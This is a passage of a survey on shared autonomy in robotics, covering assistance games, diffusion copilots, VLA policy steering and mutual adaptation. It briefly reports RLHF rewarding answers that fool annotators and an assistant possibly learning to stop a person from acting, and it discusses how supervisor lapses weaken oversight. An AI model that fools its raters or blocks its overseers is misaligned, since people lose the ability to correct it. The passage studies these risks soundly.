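Engineers also use teleoperation to record demonstrations for robots that will later work alone. Sha and colleagues tested whether their copilot improves these demonstrations. They sampled five participants from the gear-meshing study and used camera images to train a robot to imitate the successful recordings made with the copilot, then repeated this with recordings made without it.

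One comparison used two sets of recordings from the same number of attempts. This gives the copilot two possible advantages, since more attempts succeed with it and each success may be a better example. The other comparison used the same number of successes. The table shows how often the resulting robots grasped the gear and inserted it, out of 20 trials.

| Recordings used for training | Grasped | Inserted |
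|---|---|---|
| Same number of attempts, no copilot | 7 | 1 |
| Same number of attempts, with copilot | 18 | 11 |
| Same number of successes, no copilot | 6 | 0 |
| Same number of successes, with copilot | 19 | 9 |

Most of the advantage remained when the number of successes was equal. Sha and colleagues explain that people working without the copilot often succeed after large corrections, sudden recoveries and accidental contacts, which vary too much to imitate well. The differences are too large to attribute to chance in 20 trials, but they come from one task and a few participants.

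Unlike the copilot, the robot trained on the recordings needs no operator, because the gear always goes on the same shaft. If operators had chosen between shafts for reasons the camera couldn't record, the robot could at best have learned which shaft they chose most often.

### Assistance games

In most reward learning, an agent first learns what people want and then acts on it. In an *assistance game*, the person and the agent act in the same episode, and the agent learns about the person's goal while helping with it.

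The idea gained attention partly through research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* describes a simple plan that researchers used to discuss. A computer would use inverse reinforcement learning to infer human values from a huge record of human behavior, then train an AI to maximize the inferred values. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) proposed assistance games in response to some of the plan's problems.

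At each step, the human chooses an action $a^H$ and the assistant chooses $a^R$. Both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, but only the human knows $\theta$, which describes the goal. They try to maximize

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

The assistant has to choose its actions from the history of states and actions so far.

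Shared autonomy fits this description if $\theta$ is the pilot's goal and $a^H$ is the control input. Laidlaw and colleagues list Javdani and colleagues' 2015 robot-arm work among the early small-scale examples. Assistance games are broader, though, because the two players don't have to share one set of controls and can, for instance, work on different parts of a building.

The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarizes a 2016 result that a person who acts as they would alone is generally not playing the game optimally. In an example with invented numbers, two pads lie ahead, slightly to the left and right, and the best solo route to either starts straight ahead. If the pilot flies straight, the copilot has to guess which pad is the goal. With a 95% chance of landing successfully and 10 points for landing on the correct pad, the expected score is 4.75. Turning early loses the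 pilot 1 point but shows the copilot the goal, which raises the expected score to 8.5 after the deduction.

Shah and colleagues have argued for assistance over reward learning. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites them for one of the main benefits, that an assistant can reduce its uncertainty where this matters for its decisions. A copilot approaching two neighboring pads doesn't need to infer which one the pilot wants until the routes separate, and may never need to infer the pilot's preferences about a third pad. A system that finishes learning before it acts has to predict what will matter.

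Laidlaw and colleagues make a related criticism of RLHF. RLHF rewards single responses that annotators rate highly, which discourages a chat assistant from asking clarifying questions. It can also reward responses that fool the annotator. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's real goal, so a misleading answer does not increase the reward.

In an assistance game, the person is needed only while the assistant has something left to learn. If $\theta$ stays the same across episodes and the assistant learns it, the value of the human falls to zero, as it does with a fixed landing pad.

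### Solving a game with too many goals to list

The main objection to assistance games has been that they require too much computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed how to turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker, but this decision-maker has to choose a human action for every possible goal. With six human actions and ten goals, there are $6^{10}$ such plans, or about 60 million, before counting the assistant's own actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the human already knows the goal. Later studies still rarely went beyond about ten possible goals.

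Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of *Minecraft*, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the person can see the blueprint. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns one point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

They first tried PPO, the algorithm behind Schaff and Walter's copilot. It easily learned to build a house when given the blueprint. Without the blueprint, the basic version built nothing useful, and the best variant built only 7% of the house. The points system may be the reason. If a block has probability $p$ of being right, placing it earns $2p - 1$ points on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. An untrained assistant is nearly always wrong, so it first learns to stop building and then never learns to build well.

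Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the goal separately from learning how to act on it. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by simulating many sequences of moves before choosing one. Those simulations require the result of each move, but here the result depends on the blueprint and the person's next action, neither of which the assistant can observe. AssistanceZero's neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each position and what the person will do next, and the simulations use these predictions instead.

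The table shows results with a simulated human builder on houses the assistants had not trained on. "Pretrained" is an assistant that predicts the builder's next action and takes it when confident, like autocomplete. "Fine-tuned" is the same assistant after further training to imitate an expert human helper.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
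| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real participants then built the same house five times, once for practice and once in each of four conditions, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper.

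The fine-tuned assistant stands in for only the first stage of RLHF, so the study doesn't show that assistance games are better than RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the full method because a single step in *Minecraft*, such as moving left, is hard to judge on its own. They suggest trying assistance games with language models by treating each message as an action and scoring the conversation on whether it completes a task that only the user knows at the start.

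The goal in this game would be easy to give to the agent, as with the landing sites in the 2018 experiments, because a blueprint is a file and even PPO could build from one.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) describe their learning algorithms as the first that are provably efficient for games that the same human and assistant play repeatedly. They measure *assistance regret*, the gap between what the human and assistant achieve and what the best pair of fixed strategies would have achieved.

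### When the model of the person is wrong

The other main problem with assistance games, which goal inference shares, is that the assistant's model of the person can be wrong. Faster algorithms don't solve this, because optimizing better against a wrong model may only make the assistant more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that even slight errors in an inferred reward can lead to directly harmful assistance, and it proposes an empowerment reward partly to avoid this.

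People are usually assumed to act almost optimally, but this can be far from true. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models with real players. A model trained with PPO to maximize the reward finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25%. A model that imitated recordings of people predicted individual actions well but finished only 9%, probably because its small errors accumulated. The best compromise was a model that planned ahead while staying close to the imitated behavior. It finished 26%, and AssistanceZero trained with it. The recordings behind it came from only five people, so it is unclear how well it would represent people who build in unusual ways.

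People also may not know what they want yet. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies an assistant that helps someone choose repeatedly between options while they are still learning how good each one is. Someone trying an unfamiliar option may only be curious, but an assistant that assumes people choose near-optimally will mistake this for a preference. In simulation, assistants with the correct model of the person's learning improved results for all four kinds of imperfect learner. Assistants that ignored this learning could do worse than no assistance.

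*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* infers a person's biases at the same time as their goals. This covers more kinds of behavior, but the assistant must infer more from the same actions. A person who keeps steering left may want to go left or may have a habit of oversteering, and a few key presses may not be enough to tell which.

### Oversight when the person stays

A reward-learning agent that has learned something wrong will keep acting on it after the person leaves, until someone notices and retrains it. A person who stays can correct the agent immediately. In the *Minecraft* study, when a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often inferred the pattern and broke the rest.

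A person can be indispensable to a machine without controlling it. The value of the human at deployment measures how much the machine gains from the person's input, not how far the machine obeys it. At a pilot tolerance of α = 0, a copilot can depend entirely on the pilot's key presses to find the landing site and still override every one of them. Conversely, a passenger whose information is of no use to a self-driving car can still stop it with a brake that works every time.

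Corrections can also arrive too late. Suppose the landing copilot's belief favors the left pad by 99 to 1, but the pilot wants the right one. Each "right" signal multiplies the odds for the right pad by four, so the copilot changes course only after the fourth signal, when the drone may already be on the ground.

Some training objectives give the agent a reason to keep the person from acting. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the PPO assistant only for its own actions, which made it slightly more useful. They warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. A shared reward is the same whoever places the block.

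Training by takeover depends on the supervisor's attention. Li and colleagues give an upper limit on the car's expected failures while a person is supervising, which they take from earlier work. If the supervisor's own actions are always safe, the limit is

$$\frac{\kappa}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $\kappa$ is the probability that the supervisor fails to step in when the car does something unsafe. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 0.1 if the supervisor misses one unsafe action in 1,000, and 1 if the supervisor misses one in 100. So a small lapse in attention can remove most of the protection.

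A falling takeover rate may therefore mean that the car has improved or that the supervisor has stopped noticing its mistakes. Researchers could tell which by deliberately adding errors to the car's driving in simulation, then counting how many the supervisor catches and how many of the corrections take effect in time.

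## What is the human for when the machine already has a capable policy?

Engineers can train a copilot's policy on an expert's demonstrations instead of having it learn to assist by trial and error. The copilot then adjusts the policy's actions towards the pilot's commands while the machine is running. Training requires an expert, but no pilot and no feedback on how helpful the copilot was.

The expert knows the goal of each demonstration, but the engineers remove that goal from the recordings. The policy therefore learns how a competent pilot acts in each state, but not which goal the current pilot has. When there are two landing pads below, the policy has examples of steering both left and right, and only the current pilot's input can favor one direction.

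### Adding noise to the pilot's action and removing it

*To the Noise and Back* does this with a diffusion model. In training, the software mixes an expert's action with random noise, and a neural network learns to predict the noise from the mixture, the state and the number of noise steps. To generate an action from scratch, the model starts with pure noise and removes some of it at each of 50 steps. The resulting action resembles what an expert would do in that state but does not depend on the pilot's command.

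Partial diffusion keeps the connection by starting from the pilot's action $a^h$. The software first adds some noise:

$$\tilde{a} = \sqrt{1-n}\;a^h + \sqrt{n}\;\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $n$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it goes into the mixture. The model then removes noise for the matching number of steps, and the machine executes the result. Designers choose the *forward diffusion ratio*, the fraction of the 50 steps to use. At 0.4, the software adds 20 steps' worth of noise and removes it in 20 steps. At 0, the machine executes the pilot's own action, and at 1 the noise erases that action.

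Suppose, as an invented example, that experts steer at either −1, towards the left pad, or +1, towards the right pad, equally often. The pilot gives a weak push of 0.4 to the right. A perfect denoiser always returns −1 or +1. It returns +1 about 87% of the time when $n$ is 0.1, 62% when $n$ is 0.5 and 52% when $n$ is 0.9, so more noise loses more of the pilot's choice. But with too little noise, a real denoiser has only a few steps and can't move the action far, which leaves the pilot's weak push almost uncorrected. *To the Noise and Back* calls closeness to the pilot's action *fidelity* and closeness to expert behavior *conformity*.

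The same trade-off appeared in a simple navigation task with one goal on the left and one on the right. A simulated pilot trying to reach the left goal succeeded in two of ten attempts without assistance, and in most attempts with a moderate ratio. With a ratio close to 1, the paths were smooth but split evenly between the two goals.

The table shows success rates over 300 attempts for two other simulated tasks, Lunar Lander with continuous thrust and pushing a block to one of two zones. The ratio was 0.4 for the lander and 0.2 for the block.

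| Pilot | Lander alone | Lander with copilot | Block alone | Block with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 20.7% | 68.0% | 62.3% | 75.7% |
| Laggy | 21.3% | 75.0% | 42.0% | 74.3% |
| Sends only zeros | 0% | 27.0% | 0% | 40.7% |
| Expert that knows the goal | 77.7% | 78.7% | 99.0% | 94.7% |

Pairing the copilot with a pilot that sends only zeros roughly measures how well the copilot performs alone. The laggy pilot and the copilot succeeded far more often together than either did separately. In the block task, though, the copilot made the expert's performance slightly worse.

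Assistance helped people less than it helped the simulated pilots. Seventeen participants landed successfully in 1.8% of attempts alone and 32.4% with the copilot, but they still crashed in 61.2% of assisted attempts. This is possibly because the model learned only from states that experts reach, while novices also reach other states. The researchers thought this mismatch was not critical, perhaps because corrected actions bring the machine back to familiar states. Fourteen people also used a real robot arm to place a ring on one of two posts. With assistance, their success rate rose from 89% to 100%, and the average attempt fell from 209 steps to 144.

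### Intervening only when every goal agrees

Partial diffusion alters good commands as well as bad ones. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, keep the diffusion copilot but add a condition for using it. Interventional diffusion assistance (IDA) replaces the pilot's action $a^h$ with the copilot's action $a_c$ only if $a_c$ is better for every possible goal. The software checks this by computing

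$$A = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \operatorname{sign}\big(Q_g(s, a_c) - Q_g(s, a^h)\big)$$

where $G$ is the set of goals and $Q_g$ is the action value of an expert pursuing goal $g$. The copilot intervenes only when $A = 1$.

If the pilot steers towards the right pad and the copilot towards the left, each action is better for one goal, so $A$ is 0 and the pilot keeps control. If the pilot is about to flip the lander over, the copilot's action is better for both goals, so the machine executes it. This rule protects a pilot who knows the goal from a copilot that has inferred the wrong one. It can also block useful help, because the copilot can't intervene if the pilot's action is better for even one unlikely goal. McMahan and colleagues suggest that a future version could leave out unlikely goals.

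In a simulated task where an arm had to reach targets that could appear anywhere, an expert pilot hit 18.8 targets a minute alone, 18.8 with IDA and none with a diffusion copilot that altered every action. A noisy pilot improved from 1.6 to 3.3 with IDA. In Lunar Lander, with a simpler copilot network in place of the diffusion model, the noisy pilot landed successfully in 83% of attempts under IDA's condition for intervening and 58% under the intervention penalty of Tan and colleagues.

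Eight people then played Lunar Lander, with 90 attempts each in every condition.

| Condition | Landed on site | Landed elsewhere | Timed out | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 14.0% | 0.2% | 0% | 85.8% |
| Constant copilot | 68.2% | 14.4% | 13.8% | 3.6% |
| IDA | 91.7% | 0% | 0.1% | 8.2% |

The constant copilot kept the lander safe but often failed to take it where the person wanted. IDA almost eliminated these failures but led to more crashes.

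McMahan and colleagues prove that IDA does no worse than a near-optimal pilot alone, and no worse than the copilot when the pilot is very poor. The proof doesn't cover the pilots in between, who probably include most people. IDA also requires an expert's action values for each goal. To get them, the researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning with the goal visible, which requires the reward function that diffusion was meant to make unnecessary. They suggest learning the values from recorded demonstrations instead. When they replaced the real set of goals in the arm task with sampled positions, the noisy pilot still improved, but the expert's score fell from 18.8 to 18.0.

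### Denoising in a single step

Each denoising step requires another run of the network. Sun, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *FlashBack*, reduce the process to one run with a *consistency model*. They first train an ordinary diffusion model that follows a fixed path from a noisy action to a clean one. A second network, $f$, then learns to jump from any point on the path to its end. Two neighboring points on one path should lead to the same clean action, so training minimizes the difference between the network's answers:

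$$\big\|f(a_t, t) - f(a_{t-1}, t-1)\big\|^2$$

In use, the software adds no noise to the pilot's action. It treats the action as an expert action that is already noisy and converts it directly to the clean version. In the invented example, a perfect consistency model would always turn the push of 0.4 into +1, but it would also always turn a mistaken push to the left into −1.

Sun and colleagues report that in Lunar Lander, the older diffusion method took 10 to 19 milliseconds per action and the new one took 1 to 2. The game's commands are 20 milliseconds apart, so the older method was just fast enough with a small network, even though they say that the computation required had made real-time diffusion assistance nearly impossible.

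The difference is more striking in a simulated task that requires precision, plugging in a charger with half a millimeter of clearance. Four imperfect pilots working alone succeeded in 17% to 32% of attempts. The older copilot reduced all four to zero at all ten noise settings, while the basic consistency model raised them to between 29% and 70%. But the older copilot helped more when a pilot's commands to the lander were too weak. That pilot landed it in 75% of attempts alone, 93% with the older copilot and 80% with the basic consistency model.

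Ten people also inserted pegs with a real arm while watching through a side camera. They succeeded in 40 of 60 attempts without assistance and 50 of 60 with it, and the average time fell from 28.4 to 24.1 seconds. The assistance came from 180 demonstrations, which two operators recorded in an hour. Demonstrations for an expert prior can thus take little time to record when the task is narrow, but the experiment didn't test whether a robot trained on them could have inserted the pegs by itself.

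### Steering a general-purpose robot policy

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. They learn from large collections of robot data and build on models trained on text and images from the internet. Two systems from 2026 use one such model, π0.5, as a ready-made policy that a person steers, without retraining it to assist.

*SAPS* blends the finished actions with Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, giving weight $w$ to the policy's action and $1-w$ to the person's. When the joystick is still, $w$ is 1 and the policy has full control. When the person moves it, one of three rules sets $w$. Under *takeover*, $w$ is 0. Under *equal blending*, it is 0.5. The *cosine* rule uses the angle $\theta$ between the two commands:

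$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-6\cos\theta}}$$

This rule gives the policy almost all the control when its command and the person's point the same way, splits control equally when they are at right angles, and gives the person almost all of it when they are opposite. A separate rule lets the person open or close the gripper and temporarily stops the policy from reversing that choice.

Fourteen able-bodied people used a simulated arm to put cups on plates and objects in drawers. Thirteen of them also used a real arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. The table shows success rates.

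| Setting | Policy alone | Person alone | Takeover | Equal blending | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 44.0% | 75.0% |
| Real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 77.4% | 64.3% | 67.2% |

All three rules were significantly better than teleoperation on the real arm, but only the cosine rule was in simulation. Equal blending probably failed in simulation because one task required a long movement in the opposite direction to the policy's, and a person with half the control could do little more than cancel the policy's movement. With assistance, participants steered for 32% to 47% of the time on average. Unaided control was hard because people saw the real arm only through a webcam and an attempt ended if they knocked anything over.

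*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) influences the action while the policy, π0.5, is still producing it. The person speaks an instruction and the policy starts to carry it out. The system requests help when an image from the wrist camera suggests imminent contact and the policy's output would open or close the gripper. It then holds the gripper still while the person guides the movement with a joystick. The person can also step in at any time.

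The guidance uses Bayes' rule over actions, whereas earlier systems used it over goals:

$$p(a \mid u) \propto p(u \mid a)\,p(a)$$

The policy supplies $p(a)$, the actions that are plausible in this scene, and the joystick command $u$ is treated as an imprecise measurement of the action the person wants. Like a diffusion model, π0.5 turns noise into an action, over a time $t$ that runs from 0 to 1. At each step the software adds a pull towards the person's command. For one dimension of the action, the pull is

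$$\frac{1-t}{t}\left(\frac{(1-t)^2}{(1-t)^2+t^2} + \sigma_u^2\right)^{-1}(u - \hat{a})$$

where $\hat{a}$ is the current estimate of the finished action and $\sigma_u^2$ is the assumed imprecision of the joystick. Halfway through, the pull equals the whole gap between $u$ and $\hat{a}$ if $\sigma_u^2$ is 0.5, and a fifth of the gap if it is 4.5.

Song and colleagues also tried partial diffusion with π0.5, and the arm moved erratically. The model generates 32 numbers at each step but the robot uses only eight, so the joystick leaves the other 24 unspecified. Filling them with noise disrupts the relations the model has learned between the numbers.

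Seventeen novices had seven minutes to make a table match a picture. They had to open a drawer, put a grape in it, and place an avocado, a pen and a tube of toothpaste in the right containers. With spoken commands alone, the policy completed 13.7% of these sub-tasks. People completed 96.3% in 306 seconds by joystick and 91.3% in 325 seconds with Assistron. The benefit of Assistron was reduced effort, since people gave input for only 56.5% of the time and reported less mental and physical demand.

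The slower people were with the joystick, the more time they saved with Assistron (correlation 0.76). Some of that correlation comes from how the savings were measured, because a joystick run that was slow by chance makes the person look less skilled and also leaves more time to save.

### Does a capable policy make the pilot unnecessary?

Sha and colleagues, who trained a residual copilot without an expert policy, argue that methods like these only shift the difficulty to obtaining the policy, and that once a competent one exists, teleoperation often no longer limits performance. They also object that guidance can make a good policy worse, as it did in their nut-threading simulations.

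The first objection fits the simulated tasks well. McMahan and colleagues' expert policy landed in every attempt when told which of nine sites to use, compared with 91.7% for people with IDA. Letting people choose the site from a menu would therefore beat steering if the machine received the right choice more than 91.7% of the time. In one benchmark that *SAPS* used, an already strong policy completed 63.3% of five-part tasks alone and 76.7% with help from an expert user, who gave input in 13.7% of steps. With 30 attempts per condition, the difference is four attempts and could easily be chance.

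The objection is less convincing for π0.5 in unfamiliar scenes. A policy that succeeds 8.3% of the time isn't competent, so the real-arm results don't contradict Sha and colleagues' claim about competent policies. But people succeeded about twice as often with the policy as without it, so a policy can be valuable long before it is competent. The resources needed to obtain the policy also matter less when many users can share one pretrained model.

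Skilled operators gain less from *SAPS*. An expert user in the same room as the real arm succeeded in every attempt at three tasks by teleoperation, and in 93% to 98% of attempts with *SAPS*. A man with quadriplegia and long experience of controlling robots finished tasks about 16% faster with *SAPS*, with equal or better success, but preferred teleoperation. People may therefore want to keep steering even when the policy performs the task as well as they do.

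On the second objection, evidence from other groups partly supports Sha and colleagues. Constant correction ruined the charger task and stopped an expert from reaching any targets with the simulated arm. In both tasks the copilot spoiled a pilot's good actions, whereas in the nut-threading test the pilot's commands spoiled the policy's. Both problems come from combining two sources of control when one would do better alone. IDA avoids the first problem by not correcting the expert pilot. *SAPS* reduces the second by returning full control to the policy when the person lets go of the joystick, but the simulated pilots in the nut-threading test never let go.

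One reason to keep a person involved is that pretrained policies cope badly with change. In a simulated task from *SAPS*, moving an object 15 centimeters or more from its usual place reduced the success rate of one such policy, π0.5, to 22.9%, while an expert user steering the policy succeeded in over 93% of attempts. This is strong evidence about π0.5, but a better policy could remove this reason for involving a person.

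Even a policy that executes tasks well needs a person to indicate which of several valid goals they want. In the navigation task, the policy split its attempts evenly between two goals once noise had erased the pilot's input. The experiments with π0.5 are weaker evidence, because the policy received the goal in words. With Assistron, people spent 14.8% of the time speaking and 41.7% using the joystick, so most of their input went into carrying out goals they had already stated. Some of it corrected misunderstandings, as when the robot stayed at the open drawer after a participant had told it to fetch the grape.

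Testing the argument about goals would require a policy that is reliable in the scene and an ambiguous instruction, such as "put the pen in the cup" with two cups on the table. If human steering still raised the success rate, the improvement would come from people's knowledge of the intended goal, because the policy would not need their skill.

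## What does assistance do to the person being assisted?

People steer differently when a copilot is helping. In the perching study, Reddy and colleagues found that pilots flying alone sent commands at a steady rate throughout each attempt, while assisted pilots aimed the camera first and then let the copilot fly. A copilot trained on recordings of the solo flights would learn from steady input, but the pilots it assisted would stop steering partway through.

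Reddy and colleagues expected users to adapt to the interface, and suggested that modeling this could improve training.

### Two learners on one set of controls

In *mutual adaptation*, the pilot and copilot learn each other's habits at the same time. Each is part of the other's environment, so both are learning about a partner whose behavior keeps changing.

When a pilot and copilot both correct the same error, they can overcorrect. In an invented example, a lander needs a thrust of 0.4, but the pilot asks for 0.6. If only one of them corrects the error, the next attempt is right. If both correct all of it, the pilot asks for 0.4, the copilot subtracts 0.2, and the engine fires at 0.2. Both then add 0.2, the thrust returns to 0.6, and the cycle repeats. The cycle stops if one partner learns more slowly. If the pilot still corrects the whole error but the copilot corrects only a tenth of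 it, each error is a tenth the size of the last.

### Guiding a person towards a different goal

The copilots described so far treat the pilot's goal as correct. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) considers a person who picks a poor goal, such as a bottle that is too heavy for the robot arm, when the robot's software already has information about which bottle is better. The joystick only sends signals to the software, which moves the arm, so a robot that maximized task reward alone would ignore the person completely.

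Their model gives each person an *adaptability* $\rho$ between 0 and 1 (they call it α). If the person wants goal $g_h$ and sees the robot heading for a different goal $g_r$, the person's next goal $g'$ follows

$$P(g' \mid \rho, g_h, g_r) = \begin{cases} \rho & \text{if } g' = g_r \\ 1 - \rho & \text{if } g' = g_h \end{cases}$$

A person's adaptability $\rho$ ranges from 0, for someone who never switches, to 1, for someone who switches immediately. The person's goal and adaptability are initially unknown to the robot, so it keeps a joint belief over both and updates it from the person's joystick input.

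Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all people have an adaptability of 0 and half 0.75, and that the joystick always reveals the person's current goal. The robot heads for the other bottle, and the person keeps pushing towards their own. A stubborn person (adaptability 0) would always do that, while an adaptable one (0.75) would do it a quarter of the time, so the probability that this person is stubborn rises from 50% to 80%. After a second refusal, it rises to 94%.

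The reward makes the robot give way to stubborn people. In the experiment, the robot earned 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for reaching the other, and lost 0.32 for each step of open disagreement. Ignoring discounting, overruling someone who never gives in is therefore worthwhile only if the disagreement lasts three steps or fewer, because three steps lose 0.96 points and four lose 1.28. In simulation, the robot did sometimes overrule stubborn users. A user might start by pushing straight ahead, which fits both goals, and by the time the robot inferred that the user was stubborn, it was already close to the better bottle and went there.

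In the experiment, 51 participants used a joystick to clear two bottles from a table. Each person first chose which bottle the robot should take, and the researchers then made the other one the better goal. Each participant worked with one of three robots for three trials. One robot always went to the better bottle, one always helped with the person's choice, and one used the mutual adaptation model.

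With the mutual adaptation robot, 9 of 16 people went to the better bottle in the last trial, and 12 did so at least once. With the robot that followed their choice, only 2 of 17 ever switched. Participants gave the mutual adaptation robot an average trust rating of 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than the robot that ignored them. They trusted the robot that followed their choice most, but not significantly more than the mutual adaptation robot.

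These results show that people will follow a robot's lead, but not that they recognize a better goal. The bottles stood in symmetrical positions and the researchers assigned the rewards after hearing each person's choice, so participants may have had little reason to insist on it. The same method would guide people towards a worse bottle if the designers got the rewards wrong. Surprise may also explain some of the distrust of the robot that ignored its user, because the researchers describe warning people that the robot had "a mind of its own" only in the two adaptive conditions.

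*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) summarizes experiments on shared autonomy, carrying objects together and moving past each other. In all three settings, teams performed better when the person and the robot adapted to each other than when only the robot adapted, and people trusted the robot about equally in both cases.

### Helping someone who is still learning what they like

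Nikolaidis and colleagues assume that the robot already has the right answer. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan and colleagues study the case in which neither partner has it at the start. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in which someone chooses repeatedly among options ("arms") with unknown average rewards. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The person requests an arm, based on past choices and rewards.
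2. The agent sees the request and pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the agent pulled and receives the reward, which the agent never observes.

The pair tries to minimize *regret*, the reward lost by not choosing the best arm every time:

$$\bar{R}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average reward of the arm pulled in round $t$. Suppose a kitchen robot serves one of two soups, and a person would enjoy the first 80% of the time and the second 50% of the time. Each bowl of the second soup adds 0.3 to the regret.

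A person who already knows what they like is easy to help. Such a person may still make random mistakes, which researchers call *noisily optimal* behavior, but requests the best arm more often than any other. The agent can simply pull the arm requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the total expected regret then stays below a fixed limit forever. For two arms, the limit is

$$\frac{\mu^* - \mu}{\left(\sqrt{f^*} - \sqrt{f}\right)^2}$$

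where $f^*$ and $f$ are the shares of requests for the better and worse arm. If the person asks for the better soup 64% of the time, the limit is 0.3/0.04 = 7.5, equal to 25 bowls of the worse soup, however long the robot goes on serving.

The same strategy can fail with someone who is still learning. Suppose this person always requests the soup that has been best so far. They try a new soup, happen to get a poor bowl and go back to the familiar one. The robot treats their repeated requests as a settled preference and keeps serving the familiar soup. The person then learns nothing more about the new one, so the pair can stay with the familiar soup forever, even if the new one is better. The robot can prevent this by occasionally serving each soup regardless of the request, less and less often over time, and otherwise serving the soup requested most often.

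A person who learns well alone is not necessarily easy to assist. Someone who repeats a choice after a reward and switches after a failure will, without assistance, keep abandoning the best option after bad luck. But the agent can infer from each request whether the last reward was good, so it can in principle choose as well as if it received the rewards itself. In simulation, this strategy had an average regret of 3.5 with assistance, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without assistance.

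The simulations had four arms, 50 rounds, and rewards of 0 or 1. Chan and colleagues trained one agent for each type of simulated person, plus one for a person who already knows the best arm. The table shows how much each type of learner gained or lost in total reward compared with choosing alone.

| How the simulated person chooses | Agent has the right model | Agent assumes the person is noisily optimal |
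|---|---|---|
| Best arm so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeat after a reward, switch after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (each arm as often as it seems likely to be best) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (favors uncertain arms, with some randomness) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (close to the best possible learner) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the agent assumed a noisily optimal person, four of the five types did worse than with no help. The exception was the upper-credible-limit strategy, which researchers have used as a model of human behavior in such tasks. An agent trained for the first type in the table helped all four imperfect learners, so a rough model of learning can be enough. But an agent that assumed a near-perfect learner hurt every type except upper credible limit.

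All of these people are simulated, and the options don't change between rounds. In a real flight, a wrong choice also affects which choices are available afterwards.

### Keeping control at the cost of performance

People may care about how they are helped, as well as what the help achieves. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, argued that designers can't write down everything a user cares about, such as comfort or independence, so users should set the level of assistance themselves.

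The robot arm blended the user's command with its own, giving more weight to its own as confidence in the user's goal rose. Three settings controlled this: the confidence at which help began, the confidence at which it reached its maximum, and the maximum weight. Between tasks, users could ask for "more" or "less" help, and an operator changed the settings. The step size started at 0.1 and halved whenever a user reversed direction. For example, if a user with a maximum weight of 0.5 asked for more help and then for less, the maximum would rise to 0.6 and then fall to 0.55.

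In one study, all seventeen participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, settled on a level of assistance. Some chose to keep more control even though more help would have improved their performance. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) write in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* that users made such choices even after trying the best-performing setting.

Other studies with disabled users have found similar results. Collier and colleagues describe a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm either manually or in a fully autonomous mode. The autonomous mode took significantly less effort, but at the end the manual users were more satisfied on average. According to *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020), powered-wheelchair users with spinal cord injuries also preferred to keep as much control as possible,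 though the best way to share control differs from person to person.

In the kitchen study by Douglas and colleagues, healthy adults generally preferred full automation, but keeping control there meant repeated effort and frequent mistakes. Neither study can separate the effect of disability from that of the interface.

In the real-arm part of *SAPS*, none of 13 able-bodied people ranked unaided teleoperation first. Six chose takeover, four chose equal blending and three chose the cosine rule. Takeover also reduced workload from 53.8 to 36.2 on a 100-point scale. Users can evidently value help highly and still like a rule that never alters a command while they are giving it. But with only 13 votes, the order of the three rules could easily be due to chance.

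### The sense of agency

The *sense of agency* is the feeling of causing events through one's own actions. Under one prominent theory, the comparator model, people compare what they expected an action to do with what happened, and the feeling weakens when they notice a mismatch.

Collier and colleagues tested how assistance affects this feeling. Twenty-four people guided a robot arm to a small can while the software blended their direction with the direct route to the can. The software's weight $w$ was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and participants didn't know which. They then rated four statements, such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm."

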